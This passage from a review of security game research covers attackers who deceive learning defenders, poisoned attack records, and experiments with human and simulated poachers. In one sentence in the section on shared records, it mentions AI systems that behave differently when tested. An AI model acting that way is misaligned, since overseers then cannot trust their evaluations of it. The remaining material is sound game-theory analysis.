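### An attacker who imitates someone else

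Both analyses assume that the attacker chooses targets without thinking about what the defender will learn. Gan, Guo and colleagues (2019), in *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract*, consider an attacker who does think about it. In their example, a defender has one guard for two targets, and the attacker cares more about A than about B. The defender's payoff comes first in each cell:

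| | Attack on A | Attack on B |
|---|---|---|
| Guard at A | 0, 0 | −1, 1 |
| Guard at B | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |

If the defender knows these payoffs, it covers A 75% of the time and B 25%. Both targets are then worth 0.75 to the attacker. Under the usual tie-breaking assumption, the attacker chooses A, and the defender loses 0.25 on average.

Now suppose the defender has to learn the attacker's payoffs by trying different coverages and watching the responses. The attacker pretends that A is worth only 1 to him, the same as B, by always attacking whichever target has less coverage. The defender concludes that it should cover each target half the time. The attacker then attacks A, where he gets 0.5 × 3 = 1.5, twice as much as before. The defender loses 0.5 instead of 0.25.

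The defender's model in this example is accurate for every coverage, since the attacker always behaves as the model predicts. The defender expects to lose 0.5 and does lose 0.5, so there is no disappointment. As long as the attacker keeps pretending, switching to the coverage of 75% and 25% wouldn't help, because the attacker would then attack B and the defender would lose 0.75. The deception harms the defender only in comparison with facing an honest attacker, which the defender never does.

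An attacker who pretends loses some payoff while the defender is still learning. For example, when the defender covers A with probability 60% and B with probability 40%, attacking A is worth 1.2 to the attacker and attacking B only 0.6, but he has to attack B to keep up the pretense. He loses 0.6 that time but later gains 0.75 in every round, so one later round more than makes up for the loss. Gan and colleagues leave this loss out because, they argue, learning should be short compared with the period in which the defender uses what it learned.

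They prove that the result holds for security games in general. It is always optimal for the attacker to lead the defender to its maximin coverage, the one that gives the defender the most if the attacker chooses the target that is worst for it. If that coverage guards every target some but not all of the time, the attacker can do this by pretending that his gains are exactly the defender's losses. The defender could have computed its maximin coverage without any information about the attacker, so it gains nothing from learning. The coverage of 5/7 in the previous section, under which the defender loses the same amount wherever the attacker goes, is also a maximin coverage.

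### Committing to a response to what one learns

The defender's mistake is to play the best coverage against whatever type of attacker it seems to face. It could instead commit in advance to a policy, a rule that assigns a coverage to each type it might observe, and choose the policy so that an attacker gains nothing by imitating another type. *Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) illustrates this with a ranger who can patrol one of two areas and a poacher who enters one. Depending on black-market prices, the poacher is either a specialist, who mainly wants the wildlife in area 1, or a generalist, who values both areas equally. The two types are equally likely.

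| | Ranger's payoff | Specialist's payoff | Generalist's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol in 1, poacher in 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Patrol in 1, poacher in 2 | −1 | 1/3 | 1 |
| Patrol in 2, poacher in 1 | −1 | 3 | 1 |
| Patrol in 2, poacher in 2 | 0.99 | −1 | −1 |

Against an honest specialist, the ranger should patrol area 1 on 75% of days, for a value of 0.5. Against a generalist, the ranger should patrol the two areas equally, for a value of 0. In both cases the poacher is indifferent between the areas and enters area 1, since we assume he breaks ties in the ranger's favor. A specialist who imitates the generalist therefore faces equal patrols and earns 1 instead of 0.

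The ranger can fix this by patrolling area 1 very slightly more than half the time against an apparent generalist. A real generalist then enters area 2, which lowers the ranger's payoff by 0.005. A specialist who wants to pass for a generalist must also enter area 2, where he loses a third on average, so he prefers to be honest.

| Ranger's policy | Value against specialist | Value against generalist | Average |
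|---|---|---|---|
| Best coverage for the apparent type | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The same, but steering generalists to area 2 | 0.5 | −0.005 | 0.2475 |

If both types were always honest, the ranger could average 0.25, so the protection lowers its average very little. The protection works only if an impostor has to keep up the imitation after learning ends. A specialist who could imitate a generalist during learning and then enter area 1 would still earn about 1. Both papers on imitation exclude this, and *Manipulating a Learning Defender* points out that such a change would alert the defender.

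Small adjustments can also do harm. In the example with two targets, the same paper suggests that the defender could reduce B's coverage by one percentage point from whatever it learns to be optimal. An attacker who pretends to value both targets equally would then have to attack B, where he gets only 0.51. But under the same rule, an honest attacker would face coverages of 75% and 24%. He too would prefer B, and the defender would lose 0.76, which is worse than being deceived. The defender therefore has to choose the coverages for all the types together. *Imitative Follower Deception* proves that in Stackelberg games generally, no fast algorithm can come close to the best policy unless P = NP, which most computer scientists believe is false. In security games with a finite list of types, *Manipulating a Learning Defender* gives a fast exact method.

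The finite list is a restriction. If the attacker in the two-target game could also pretend that A is worth 1.1 to him, a defender who had adjusted its coverage only for the value of 1 would learn to cover A about 52% of the time, and the attacker would get 1.43. For long or unknown lists, Gan and colleagues propose a policy modeled on quantal response. When several targets are equally attractive to the apparent type, the defender randomly chooses which one to steer the attacker to, favoring those that are better for the defender. This doesn't hurt an honest attacker, who is indifferent among them, but an impostor can no longer count on attacking the target he wants.

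They compared these policies in randomly generated games with up to 100 attacker types each. When the types were random, the defender lost very little by ignoring deception. When the types also included an attacker whose gains are the defender's losses, the loss was large. The best policy recovered much of it, and the randomized policy usually performed somewhere between the best policy and ignoring deception. Deception is therefore most damaging when the defender would believe it faces such an opponent, which is plausible in security. The attackers were simulated and perfectly rational, so the results do not show whether people would imitate other types this skillfully.

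The effect of deception varies widely in other games. *Imitative Follower Deception* constructs a game in which a leader that ignores deception gets an arbitrarily small fraction of what it could have had. In another game, a version of the prisoner's dilemma, the follower pretends to prefer cooperation and has to keep cooperating to maintain the pretense, which leaves both players better off.

### Planting attacks in shared records

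A park's records usually combine attacks by many poachers, so a deceptive poacher controls only some of the data. In *Countering Attacker Data Manipulation in Security Games*, Butler, Nguyen and Sinha study a defender who fits a single QR model to all attackers. Most of the attackers follow QR with some true λ, but one is perfectly rational. He adds misleading attacks to the records, then attacks his best target once the defender has chosen its coverage. Unlike the imitators above, he stops pretending after the learning stage, much as some AI systems behave differently when they are being tested.

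The fitted λ makes the attacker's average expected value under the model equal the average in the records. Extra attacks on the least attractive target lower the recorded average and make the population look less rational, and extra attacks on the most attractive target do the opposite. Butler and colleagues prove that the deceiver can produce any λ between two limits but none outside them.

The three buildings from the first section show how wide this range can be. Under the coverage (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), buildings A, B and C are worth 2.0, 2.9 and 2.5 to an attacker, and attackers with λ = 0.76 average about 2.57. Suppose the deceiver plants one attack for every five honest ones. If he always attacks A, the average falls to 2.47 and the fitted λ falls to about 0.04, almost random behavior. If he always attacks B, the average rises to 2.62 and the fitted λ rises to about 1.24. More records do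 not narrow this range if the deceiver's share stays the same.

To counter deception, Butler and colleagues use the fitted λ to compute the interval of true values that could have produced it, given the value a deceiver would want the defender to learn. The defender then chooses the coverage with the best worst case over that interval, while allowing for the deceiver's own attacks. In more than 200 generated games for each setting, with 50 honest attacks on each of five coverages, this gave the defender significantly higher utility than ignoring the deception did. The test favored the method because the honest attackers followed QR and the defender knew the deceiver's share of the attacks. It also assumed that the deceiver expects a naive defender, and a deceiver who anticipated the correction might plant a different value.

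Even when the protection works, a wider interval makes the defender give up more by preparing for values of λ that turn out to be false. Finding the interval is also slow, since each step of the search requires solving the deceiver's problem. In larger games, the search reached the researchers' limit of 100 minutes.

### Which remedies carry over

The optimizer's curse arises from accidental errors, whereas a deceptive follower causes errors deliberately because he knows which coverage the search will then select. Some remedies for accidental errors fail when the errors are deliberate.

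More data and more varied coverages help with accidental errors, but against a consistent impostor they only give the defender a more precise estimate of the type he is imitating. Testing the model on a second batch of attacks also fails, because the impostor produced that batch too. Shrinkage has little effect because an impostor who never deviates from the type he imitates produces very little noise. A defender could use its prior to discount types that seem unlikely, but in security, a type that gains from every loss the defender suffers is among the likelier ones.

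The limit of twice the largest error also covers planted errors, if the defender measures them against what the attacker will do after learning. The defender can't determine the largest such error from the records alone. Butler and colleagues get it by assuming they know the deceiver's share of the attacks, and a defender with a credible upper bound on that share could do something similar.

A robust commitment, chosen to limit the loss when the follower departs from the prediction, protects against both kinds of error. The maximin coverage is the extreme case because it uses no data about the attacker, so he has nothing to falsify. But in the game with two targets, the defender loses 0.5 with it, the same as against the impostor. Choosing it from the start only saves the trouble of learning, and it gives up the 0.25 the defender could have gained from an honest attacker. A well-designed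 policy can keep most of that gain, but it requires a list of the types an attacker might imitate and does not protect against accidental errors.

How much of this protection a defender needs depends on who produces its data. A single attacker who expects to face the same defender for years has good reason to mislead it. One poacher among hundreds has less reason, because they would bear the whole loss from a misleading attack but share the benefit with all the others. Accidental errors are therefore probably a larger problem than deception in most parks.

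## Laboratory games: modeling human attackers or guarding without a model

Between 2011 and 2013, researchers based mainly at the University of Southern California paid hundreds of people to attack optimized coverages in an online game. The first results favored fitting a model of the attacker. A year later, a rule that needed no data on attackers did better, and a year after that, a different model outperformed the rule.

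### The guards and the treasure

The game imitates the security problem at Los Angeles airport. It has three guards and eight gates, which represent the airport's eight terminals. For each gate, the player sees the probability that it is guarded, what he wins if it is unguarded, what he loses if it is guarded, and the defender's payoffs. He then picks one gate to attack. Most players came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and earned a bonus that depended on their points.

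The researchers fix the coverage before anyone plays, so the attacks in the test come from human players rather than a behavior model. If a player attacks gate 4, the defender's score is its expected payoff from an attack on gate 4 under that coverage, which removes the luck of where the guards happened to stand. The realized value is the average of these scores over all players.

In 2011, Yang, Kiekintveld and colleagues introduced BRQR, or Best Response to Quantal Response, in *Improving Resource Allocation Strategy against Human Adversaries in Security Games*. BRQR is the two-stage approach with QR as the behavior model, so only λ has to be fitted. Yang and colleagues' extended study in 2013 compared BRQR with several other methods on seven sets of payoffs. BRQR did significantly better than the maximin coverage in all seven, and better than the coverage designed for a perfectly rational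 attacker in six. Players chose a gate other than the one with the highest expected value about two thirds of the time.

The strongest earlier alternative was COBRA, which protects the defender against any choice that is nearly as good for the attacker as his best one. BRQR did significantly better in five of the seven games. COBRA ignores every gate below its cutoff, and in one game it left a gate unguarded because a successful attack there would earn the player only 1 point. But 14% of players attacked that gate, and the defender lost 6 points each time.

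### Predicted and realized value in eleven games

Yang and colleagues report how well each coverage did against people, but not how well the model predicted it would do. They print the payoffs, the coverages and the players' choices, which are enough to calculate both. The table below gives both results for BRQR with λ = 0.76. Games 1 to 7 are those already mentioned. Games 8 to 11 come from a second experiment, for which the researchers picked payoffs where BRQR and a revised version of it chose very different coverages. In most games, between 80 and 90 people faced each coverage.

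| Game | Defender's payoff if the least guarded gate falls | Attacks there, predicted | Attacks there, actual | Predicted value | Realized value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 and −5 (two gates) | 11% | 14% | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| 2 | −1 | 7% | 21% | 2.15 | 1.27 |
| 3 | −3 | 5% | 14% | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 4 | −10 | 2% | 13% | 0.42 | −0.13 |
| 5 | −1 | 6% | 19% | −0.78 | −0.62 |
| 6 | −1 (two gates) | 33% | 48% | −1.05 | −0.68 |
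| 7 | −1 | 18% | 41% | −1.37 | −1.04 |
| 8 | −9 | 4% | 12% | −0.88 | −1.19 |
| 9 | −5 | 3% | 16% | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 10 | −1 | 8% | 14% | 0.86 | 1.26 |
| 11 | −1 | 15% | 29% | 0.06 | 0.09 |

In every game, people attacked the least guarded gate more often than QR predicted. This hurt the defender when the gate was valuable. When the gate was nearly worthless to the defender, the extra attacks usually helped, because they replaced attacks on gates where the defender had more to lose. Game 2 is an exception because the defender expected to gain from attacks on several of the other gates, so even a small loss at the least guarded gate was worse than expected.

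On average, the defender got 0.18 less than predicted over the eleven games and 0.09 less over the first seven, which are small shortfalls on a payoff scale of −10 to 10. Smith and Winkler's theorem doesn't require a large shortfall, since QR's error is the same every time. Games 5 to 7 also came from the earlier experiment that had supplied the value of λ, and in all three the defender did better than predicted.

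Game 9 shows how large the loss can be when this mistake matters. BRQR guarded gate 3 only 5% of the time, and a successful attack there would have gained the player 1 point and lost the defender 5. The revised model, which Yang and colleagues call QRRU, adds a bonus to the attractiveness of the least guarded gate, and its coverage put a guard at gate 3 on 35% of days. None of the 85 or so players attacked gate 3 under that coverage, and the realized value was 1.66. Plain QR would have predicted almost the same value for it, 1.59, but it predicted 2.43 for the coverage that BRQR chose, so the search rejected the better coverage. The disappointment was 1.48 and the regret at least 0.71, measured entirely with human choices. The game was picked to bring out the difference, so it is weak evidence of how often losses of this size occur.

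### A rule that limits the cost of surprises

In 2012, Pita, John and colleagues proposed a way to choose coverage without estimating how people err. Their method, MATCH, appeared in *A Robust Approach to Addressing Human Adversaries in Security Games*. It first finds b, the attacker's best target under a coverage x. The defender then maximizes γ, the payoff that it counts on from an attack on b, subject to a condition for every other target j:

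γ − Dⱼ(x) ≤ β · (U_b(x) − Uⱼ(x))

Here Uⱼ is the attacker's expected payoff at target j and Dⱼ is the defender's. The left-hand side is what the defender loses when the attacker chooses j instead of b, and the right-hand side contains what the attacker gives up by that choice. If a mistake lowers the attacker's payoff by 2 points, it can lower the defender's by at most 2 points when β = 1 and at most 1 point when β = 0.5.

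At β = 0, the defender may not lose anything from a deviation, and MATCH gives the same worst-case protection as the maximin coverage. If β is very large, the condition stops mattering except when targets are tied, and MATCH gives the best coverage against a perfectly rational attacker. The three-building example from the first section shows what happens in between:

| β | Coverage of A, B, C | Loss from attack on A | Loss from attack on B | Loss from attack on C |
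|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.61, 0.03, 0.35 | 3.87 | 3.87 | 3.87 |
| 1 | 0.57, 0.22, 0.22 | 4.31 | 3.14 | 4.71 |
| Very large | 0.55, 0.35, 0.10 | 4.52 | 2.58 | 5.42 |

A rational attacker chooses B in every row, given the usual tie-breaking in the last one. A defender who is certain of this should use the last coverage and lose 2.58. The coverage for β = 1 raises the loss from an attack on B to 3.14 but lowers the loss from an attack on C from 5.42 to 4.71. At that coverage, an attacker who picks C over B gives up 1.57, and the defender loses 1.57 more.

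MATCH doesn't predict how often people will make each mistake, but it still relies on an assumption about their behavior. It lets the defender lose more from mistakes that lose the attacker more, which makes sense only if people rarely make mistakes that lose them a lot. MATCH measures the attacker's loss in expected value, just as QR does. If people judge targets in some other way, they may often make choices that look like large mistakes by that measure.

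### The 2012 experiment

Pita and colleagues tested MATCH against BRQR with 363 people, who played 8,823 games in total. They set β to 1 throughout, without tuning it. Their first test used four sets of payoffs that Yang and colleagues had chosen as representative. The two methods produced similar coverages, differing by at most 12.6 percentage points at any gate. MATCH did significantly better in two of the four games, with no significant difference in the others.

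To separate the methods, the researchers generated 1,000 sets of payoffs and picked 100 for which the two methods' coverages ranged from almost identical to very different. In all of these games, the attacker's payoffs were either negatively correlated with the defender's or uncorrelated with them. This stage had 253 participants, and 25 to 42 of them faced both coverages in each game. MATCH did significantly better in 42 games and BRQR in 6, and the other 52 showed no significant difference. If the two methods had been equally good in every game, chance would have produced about five significant results in all, far fewer than MATCH's 42. The 52 games without a significant difference are harder to interpret, because 25 to 42 people are too few to reveal a modest difference.

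Pita and colleagues then checked whether QR had predicted the choices. A standard test of fit rejected its predictions in 83 of the 100 games:

| | MATCH better | No significant difference | BRQR better |
|---|---|---|---|
| QR's predictions rejected | 40 | 40 | 3 |
| Not rejected | 2 | 12 | 3 |

Their explanation is that BRQR gives minimal coverage to targets the model predicts few people will attack, so the defender loses heavily if many do. In Yang and colleagues' games, people consistently attacked the least guarded gate more than QR predicted, which supports this explanation. MATCH limits the damage at such a gate in proportion to the attacker's own loss. In the 17 games where the test did not reject QR, MATCH had no advantage, doing better in two while BRQR did better in three.

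A badly estimated λ could also have caused the poor fit. The researchers therefore took 15 of the 42 games that MATCH had won, used the earlier choices to estimate a separate λ for each, and computed new BRQR coverages. The estimates ranged from 0.01, which implies almost random behavior, to 1.39. In one game, changing λ from 0.75 to 0.48 hardly affected the coverage, but in another, changing it to 0.43 shifted the coverage by a total of about 40 percentage points across the gates.

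Forty-one people then played against both methods in all 15 games. MATCH did significantly better in eight, and BRQR in none. The test rejected QR's predictions in all 15, so a better λ had not fixed the model. The better λ may have helped somewhat, since seven of MATCH's wins turned into draws. But the researchers chose the games because MATCH had won them, so some of those wins were probably lucky and would have disappeared on a second test even if nothing had changed.

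Standard software also solves MATCH's optimization problem orders of magnitude faster than BRQR's, because MATCH's is linear apart from the choice of the attacker's best target. Pita (2012) writes in his doctoral thesis, *The Human Element*, that a US Coast Guard application used MATCH to randomize patrols, although in the abstract he describes the method as still under evaluation there.

### A better model of the same players

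The 2012 results cast doubt on the whole effort to model attackers. In *Modeling human adversary decision making in security games*, Nguyen, Pita and colleagues (2013) wrote that the effectiveness of this modeling "remains in question". As a co-author, Pita helped challenge his own method. The full study by Nguyen and colleagues replaced QR with SUQR, which scores targets by a weighted sum instead of expected value. It involved 547 people and 11,102 games.

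Nguyen and colleagues tested SUQR on the choices from the 100 games of 2012. Its predictions passed the test of fit in 51% of the games, and QR's passed in 8%. QR's figure is below the 17% that Pita and colleagues reported for almost the same λ, and Nguyen and colleagues do not explain the difference. A version of SUQR with two more weights, for the defender's reward and penalty, passed in 44% of the games, so the extra weights did not help.

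Passing in half of the games still leaves many wrong predictions, but the search needs the model mainly to rank coverages correctly. Game 9 makes a useful check, because the weights came from other people playing other games:

| Coverage in game 9 | QR's prediction | SUQR's prediction | Realized value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen by BRQR | 2.43 | −0.33 | 0.95 |
| Chosen with the revised model, QRRU | 1.59 | 1.27 | 1.66 |

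For BRQR's coverage, SUQR's error is nearly as large as QR's, but in the opposite direction. SUQR predicts that 29% of people will attack the thinly guarded gate 3, and QR predicts 3%, when 16% did. SUQR still ranks the two coverages correctly. A search with QR picks BRQR's coverage, which QR overrates, but a search with SUQR would avoid it, so SUQR's error there would never hurt the defender.

The new method, which Nguyen and colleagues called SU-BRQR, works like BRQR but optimizes the coverage against SUQR. They compared it with MATCH on 22 new sets of payoffs, with at least 45 people for each game. SU-BRQR did significantly better in 13 games and MATCH in one, though many of the differences were modest. SU-BRQR had the higher average in 16 games, but it led by at most 0.4 points in eight of them.

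Since the weights came from only 33 people, this is good evidence that a small model fitted to little data can outperform a robust rule on new choices. It also suggests that Pita and colleagues were right about QR, but that the problem was how QR measures attractiveness. SUQR gives coverage its own large weight, so it predicts that an almost unguarded gate will attract attackers even if there is little to win.

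### Experts and larger games

The weights were learned from online workers and might have suited only that kind of player, so Nguyen and colleagues repeated the test, with the same weights, on 27 current or former members of an Israeli military intelligence unit. They also tried a game with 24 gates and nine guards, first with the old weights and then with weights refitted to 388 choices from that larger game.

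| Players and game | SU-BRQR better | No significant difference | MATCH better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online workers, 8 gates | 13 | 8 | 1 |
| Intelligence experts, 8 gates | 6 | 13 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 gates, old weights | 8 | 11 | 3 |
| Online workers, 24 gates, refitted weights | 11 | 10 | 1 |

The experts played closer to perfect rationality than the online workers did, with a fitted λ of 0.91 against 0.77, but they were still far from it. Coverage designed for a perfectly rational attacker had a lower average than SU-BRQR in all 22 games, significantly so in 19. But SU-BRQR's advantage over MATCH nearly disappeared, with a higher average in only 11 of the 22 games, so the score of 6 to 3 is weak evidence that the model transferred to the experts better than the rule did. Nguyen and colleagues estimated new weights for the experts but could not get enough of their time to test them.

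In the larger game, SU-BRQR had the higher average in 14 of 22 games with the old weights and in 18 after the weights were refitted to new data. The weight on coverage went from −9.85 to −15.29, which means that ten more percentage points of coverage cut the estimated odds of an attack on a gate by 78% instead of 63%. A defender who used the old weights in the larger game would therefore have underestimated how strongly its guards deterred attackers. Perhaps people who have to compare 24 gates look for the least guarded ones instead of weighing every number.

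The researchers had an advantage that many defenders lack, because they refitted the weights to choices from the same kind of game shortly before using them, and the new players came from the same online marketplace. A defender with no earlier attacks to learn from could still use MATCH if it knew what the attacker stood to gain and lose.

### Giving the rule a model

Nguyen and colleagues also tried to improve MATCH. One version, SU-MATCH, measures the attacker's mistakes by SUQR's weighted sum instead of expected value. It did significantly better than plain MATCH in 11 of the 22 games and worse in three. Another version keeps expected value but tunes β. It finds the MATCH coverage for each of 100 values of β between 0 and 5, then keeps the coverage with the highest value against a SUQR attacker. This version did better than plain MATCH in six games and worse in one.

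SU-BRQR beat each of these versions by 8 games to 2. When the researchers combined the two changes, its lead fell to 5 games to 3, with no significant difference in the other 14. Most of the gain over plain MATCH came from a better description of what attracts people, and a robust rule could use that description too. The choice between modeling and robustness is therefore less stark than it appeared in the early papers.

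Tuning β is also subject to the optimizer's curse, because it selects the coverage with the highest predicted value. But the computer compares only 100 coverages, and each limits how much the defender can lose if the attacker makes an unexpected choice. SU-BRQR can search every possible coverage, including those that are good only if the model is right. Against the eight-gate players, for whom the model was fairly accurate, this wider search brought at most a small gain. Nguyen and colleagues preferred SU-BRQR partly because tuning β takes a lot of computing in large games. They did not test the combined version against the experts or in the 24-gate game, where the old weights fitted worse and limiting the defender's losses might have helped more.

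### Reading the scores

All of these scores come from games that the researchers selected to compare the methods. For their 22 sets of payoffs, Nguyen and colleagues generated 100 candidates at each of 11 levels of conflict between the two sides. At each level, they kept the one where the competing methods disagreed most about coverage and one where they disagreed moderately. This is a sensible way to compare methods, since experiments with people can't reveal a difference between two nearly identical coverages. But a score of 13 to 1 doesn't show that a defender would benefit from SU-BRQR in 13 of 22 ordinary games. In the four representative games of 2012, MATCH and BRQR chose almost the same coverages, so a defender facing payoffs like those would have gained little by choosing the better method.

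The scores also compare one method with another, and neither Pita and colleagues nor Nguyen and colleagues report how far realized values fell short of predicted ones. SU-BRQR's wins show that its coverages were better than MATCH's, but are consistent with either a large shortfall or none. Other researchers later used the 2013 choices to train new predictors.

In the main comparisons, the players also knew more than most attackers would, because the screen showed them the exact coverage. A shorter paper with the same title as the MATCH study, also by Pita, John and colleagues (2012), included games in which players could observe the guards only a little or not at all. It extended both BRQR and MATCH to allow for an attacker's mistaken beliefs about the coverage. The defender in the main comparisons did not change the coverage in response to attacks, whereas a poacher who returns to the same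 park every month can learn from what happened last time.

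## Repeated games: predicting responses to coverage nobody has tried

A defender who patrols the same park for years can keep correcting its behavior model. Each round, it fits the model to the recorded attacks, optimizes the coverage, deploys it, and adds the attacks that follow to its records. But the search tends to favor untried coverages, so in the first few rounds the defender is likely to deploy coverages it knows very little about.

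### One ranger and two cells

The exposed attack surface is the set of combinations of coverage and target features that the defender has seen attackers respond to. It can stay small no matter how many attacks the defender records.

Suppose a park has one ranger and two cells, a rich one with six animals and a poor one with two. A successful attack costs the defender the number of animals in the cell. The ranger covers the rich cell 75% of the time and the poor cell 25%, so the expected loss is 1.5 wherever the poachers go, and they attack the two cells equally often. The defender fits a simple version of SUQR, with one weight on coverage and one on animals. All of the following weights match the data perfectly:

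| Weight on coverage | Weight on animals | Attacks on the rich cell, current coverage | Attacks on the rich cell, equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| −8 | 1 | 50% | 98% |
| −4 | 0.5 | 50% | 88% |
| 0 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 4 | −0.5 | 50% | 12% |

More attacks under the current coverage would not tell these rows apart, but attacks under another coverage would.

The weights 4 and −0.5 are absurd, since they imply that guards attract poachers and animals repel them. If the fitting program returns them anyway, the search stations the ranger permanently at the poor cell, because the model predicts that almost every poacher will follow him there and that the defender will lose about 0.01. If the true weights are −4 and 0.5, almost every poacher goes to the unguarded rich cell instead, and the defender loses nearly 6. The next fit would correct the weights, but only after a round of heavy losses.

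### Five rounds with the same poachers

*A Game of Thrones* (Kar, Fang and colleagues, 2015) reported a similar result after testing behavior models over several rounds. Online workers played poachers who each set one snare in a park of 25 cells, with nine rangers on patrol. Players saw every cell's coverage, the reward for success and the penalty for getting caught, which was always −1. The reward was the number of animals in the cell, minus up to two points for the cell's distance from the player's starting point.

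The researchers compared five methods on four maps. Each map had 96 animals, which were concentrated near the center on one map and near the edges on another, and were scattered at random on the other two. Each combination of method and map had its own group of 42 to 49 people. About 38 people in each group completed all five rounds, which took a little more than two weeks. In the first round, every group faced the maximin coverage because the defender had no data yet. After each round, the researchers refitted the group's model, computed a new coverage and invited the same people back.

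SUQR had done well in one-shot games, but here it failed after the first round. Its fitted weight on coverage was 2.88 on the central map and 1.44 on the edge map, which implies that players preferred guarded cells, but they had avoided the most heavily guarded ones. Its weight on reward was negative on both maps. Kar and colleagues proved that when the weight on coverage is positive, the optimal coverage involves no randomness. Nine cells then always have a ranger and 16 never do, so a poacher who knows which cells are unguarded can always succeed.

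They suspected that SUQR was wrong to treat coverage linearly, and replaced x with a weighted probability:

f(x) = δx^γ / (δx^γ + (1 − x)^γ)

With δ = 2.2 and γ = 2.4, values from one of their examples, players treat a 10% chance of meeting a ranger as about 1%, a 25% chance as 14%, and a 50% chance as 69%. In prospect theory, a well-known account of choice under risk, people do the opposite and exaggerate small probabilities. Kar (2017), in *When AI helps Wildlife Conservation*, suggests that people may judge probabilities differently when they choose among 25 options instead of two or three.

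The weight on coverage became negative after this change, as one would expect. The first-round coverage may have contributed to the original problem. Maximin coverage puts more guards where there are more animals, as in the two-cell example, so the data could hardly separate the effect of guards from that of animals. Only the distance deduction made rewards vary separately from coverage.

The new formula did not remove this uncertainty. Kar fitted its six parameters to the first-round choices on the central map with two different programs, which gave weights on coverage of −2.3 and −4.3. On the edge map, the two weights were −1.6 and −4.3. *Learning Bounded Rationality Models of the Adversary in Repeated Stackelberg Security Games* (Kar, Fang and colleagues, 2015), a workshop version of the study, also warns that a model's performance may depend heavily on the fitting method.

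Kar and colleagues chose the features of the new formula by testing its predictions on held-back choices. Using animals and distance as separate features instead of the combined reward roughly halved the squared error, from 0.20 to 0.10 on the central map. But the held-back choices were also responses to the maximin coverage, so the test did not show how well the formula predicts responses to new coverage.

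### The loss in the second round

The researchers used the new formula in three existing methods. P-SUQR fits one set of weights to all the players. P-BSUQR fits separate weights to each attack, to allow for differences between poachers. P-RSUQR also fits several sets of weights, but it chooses the coverage that does best against the worst of them. The other two methods were a fixed maximin coverage and the researchers' own model, SHARP. The defender's scores came from the players' actual choices:

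| Method | Round 2, compared with maximin | Later rounds, compared with maximin |
|---|---|---|
| P-SUQR | Worse | Better from round 3 on the central map and from round 4 on the edge map |
| P-RSUQR | Worse | Better in rounds 4 and 5 on the central map |
| P-BSUQR | Worse | Worst of the five methods on both maps |
| SHARP | Better | Better |

On the edge map, the defender's average payoff in the second round was −0.18 with maximin, −0.10 with SHARP and −5.26 with P-SUQR. The maximin coverage was also available to the P-SUQR search, so the model's predicted payoff for the chosen coverage must have been at least as high as its prediction for maximin. If the model described the first round reasonably well, its prediction for maximin was close to maximin's actual payoff. The P-SUQR coverage therefore probably fell about five points short of its predicted payoff, on a map where no cell was worth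 more than ten.

P-SUQR later improved without any change to its formula. By the third round, the players had seen a wider range of coverages, so the model had more varied responses to learn from. But P-SUQR needed all five rounds to overtake maximin in total payoff on the central map, and neither P-BSUQR nor P-RSUQR matched maximin's total on either map. P-BSUQR's poor result matters because an early version of PAWS, a program for planning ranger patrols, used the same approach.

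A round in a real park can last for months, and a better model can't bring back the animals killed during it. Kar and colleagues add that rangers may lose confidence in the method after a bad start, and that the defender may have to start again when the park changes. Their example is Murchison Falls National Park in Uganda, where an oil refinery and the return of rhinos could make the old data obsolete. A defender could reduce the early losses by penalizing coverages in areas where its predictions are uncertain, as some patrol planners do.

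### What SHARP adds

SHARP weights probabilities nonlinearly. It also accounts for how poachers react to earlier successes and failures, and it uses their experience with similar cells to estimate how they will respond to unfamiliar ones.

The players did seem to react to their results. Of those who had succeeded in one round, 75% attacked the same or a similar kind of cell in the next, compared with 52% of those who had failed. This difference alone does not prove that success brought them back, because players who like lightly guarded cells succeed more often and may return to such cells anyway. Kar therefore ran a controlled test in which two groups saw the same maximin coverage in two rounds. In the first round, one group was certain to succeed because it faced no rangers, and the other was certain to fail because it faced a ranger in every cell. In the second round, 96% of the first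 group returned to the same or a similar kind of cell, compared with 36% of the second group.

To use this, SHARP calculates a vulnerability for each combination of coverage, animals and distance that players have attacked in a round:

V = (successes − failures) / (successes + failures)

The average of V over the rounds so far is the cell's attractiveness, A. If nobody has attacked a particular combination, SHARP estimates V from the five most similar ones, giving more weight to the closest. The attractiveness then adjusts the score that determines the probability of attack:

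(1 − dA) · [w₁f(x) + w₄D] + (1 + dA) · [w₂φ + w₃P]

Here φ is the number of animals, D is the distance and P is the penalty. A high A gives more weight to the animals and less to the guards and the distance. The factor d controls the size of the adjustment. It rises from 1/4 after the first round to 1/3 after the second, 1/2 after the third and 1 after the fourth. The reasoning is that the defender has seen more of the attack surface by the later rounds.

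In one of the researchers' examples, a cell has two animals, 25% coverage and a distance of 4. All nine players who attacked it in the first round succeeded, so its attractiveness is 1. With d = 1/4, its score rises from about −0.3 to 0.8, which roughly triples the odds of an attack there relative to a cell whose score stays the same.

SHARP outperformed the other methods in every round after the first. A version with d fixed at 1 did worse than SHARP but better than P-SUQR. But in the second round on the edge map, SHARP beat maximin by only 0.08 points, so most of its advantage over P-SUQR there came from avoiding a severe loss that a defender without any model would also have avoided.

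Some of that advantage may have nothing to do with memory. A cell with coverage x has an expected vulnerability of (1 − x) − x, or 1 − 2x. SHARP therefore predicts more attacks on the kinds of cells that had few guards in the first round, even if the players remember nothing, which makes the search less likely to leave such cells open. Consistent with this, Kar and colleagues found that when the model left out attractiveness, the second-round coverage left several cells with animals unguarded. *Comparing human behavior models in repeated Stackelberg security games* (2016), the journal version of the study, also tested a reinforcement-learning model, which learns from the results of past actions. It did poorly compared with SHARP, so modeling feedback alone was not enough.

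The values of d are also hard to apply outside the experiment, because they depend on the number of rounds left and a park service does not know which round will be its last. They do not depend on which coverages the defender has tried. When d is close to zero, SHARP's formula is almost the same as P-SUQR's, so a small d reduces the adjustment for memory but does not protect the defender against badly fitted weights.

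The journal version also reports an experiment with wildlife security experts at Bukit Barisan Selatan National Park in Indonesia, and presents it as evidence of SHARP's superiority. These experts know far more about poaching than online workers do. But they were playing a game, not facing actual patrols, and their job is to stop poachers, so they may not choose as poachers would. In all of these experiments, the defender had data on every attack when fitting the models, whereas rangers in a real park miss some.

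### When accuracy does not lead to better coverage

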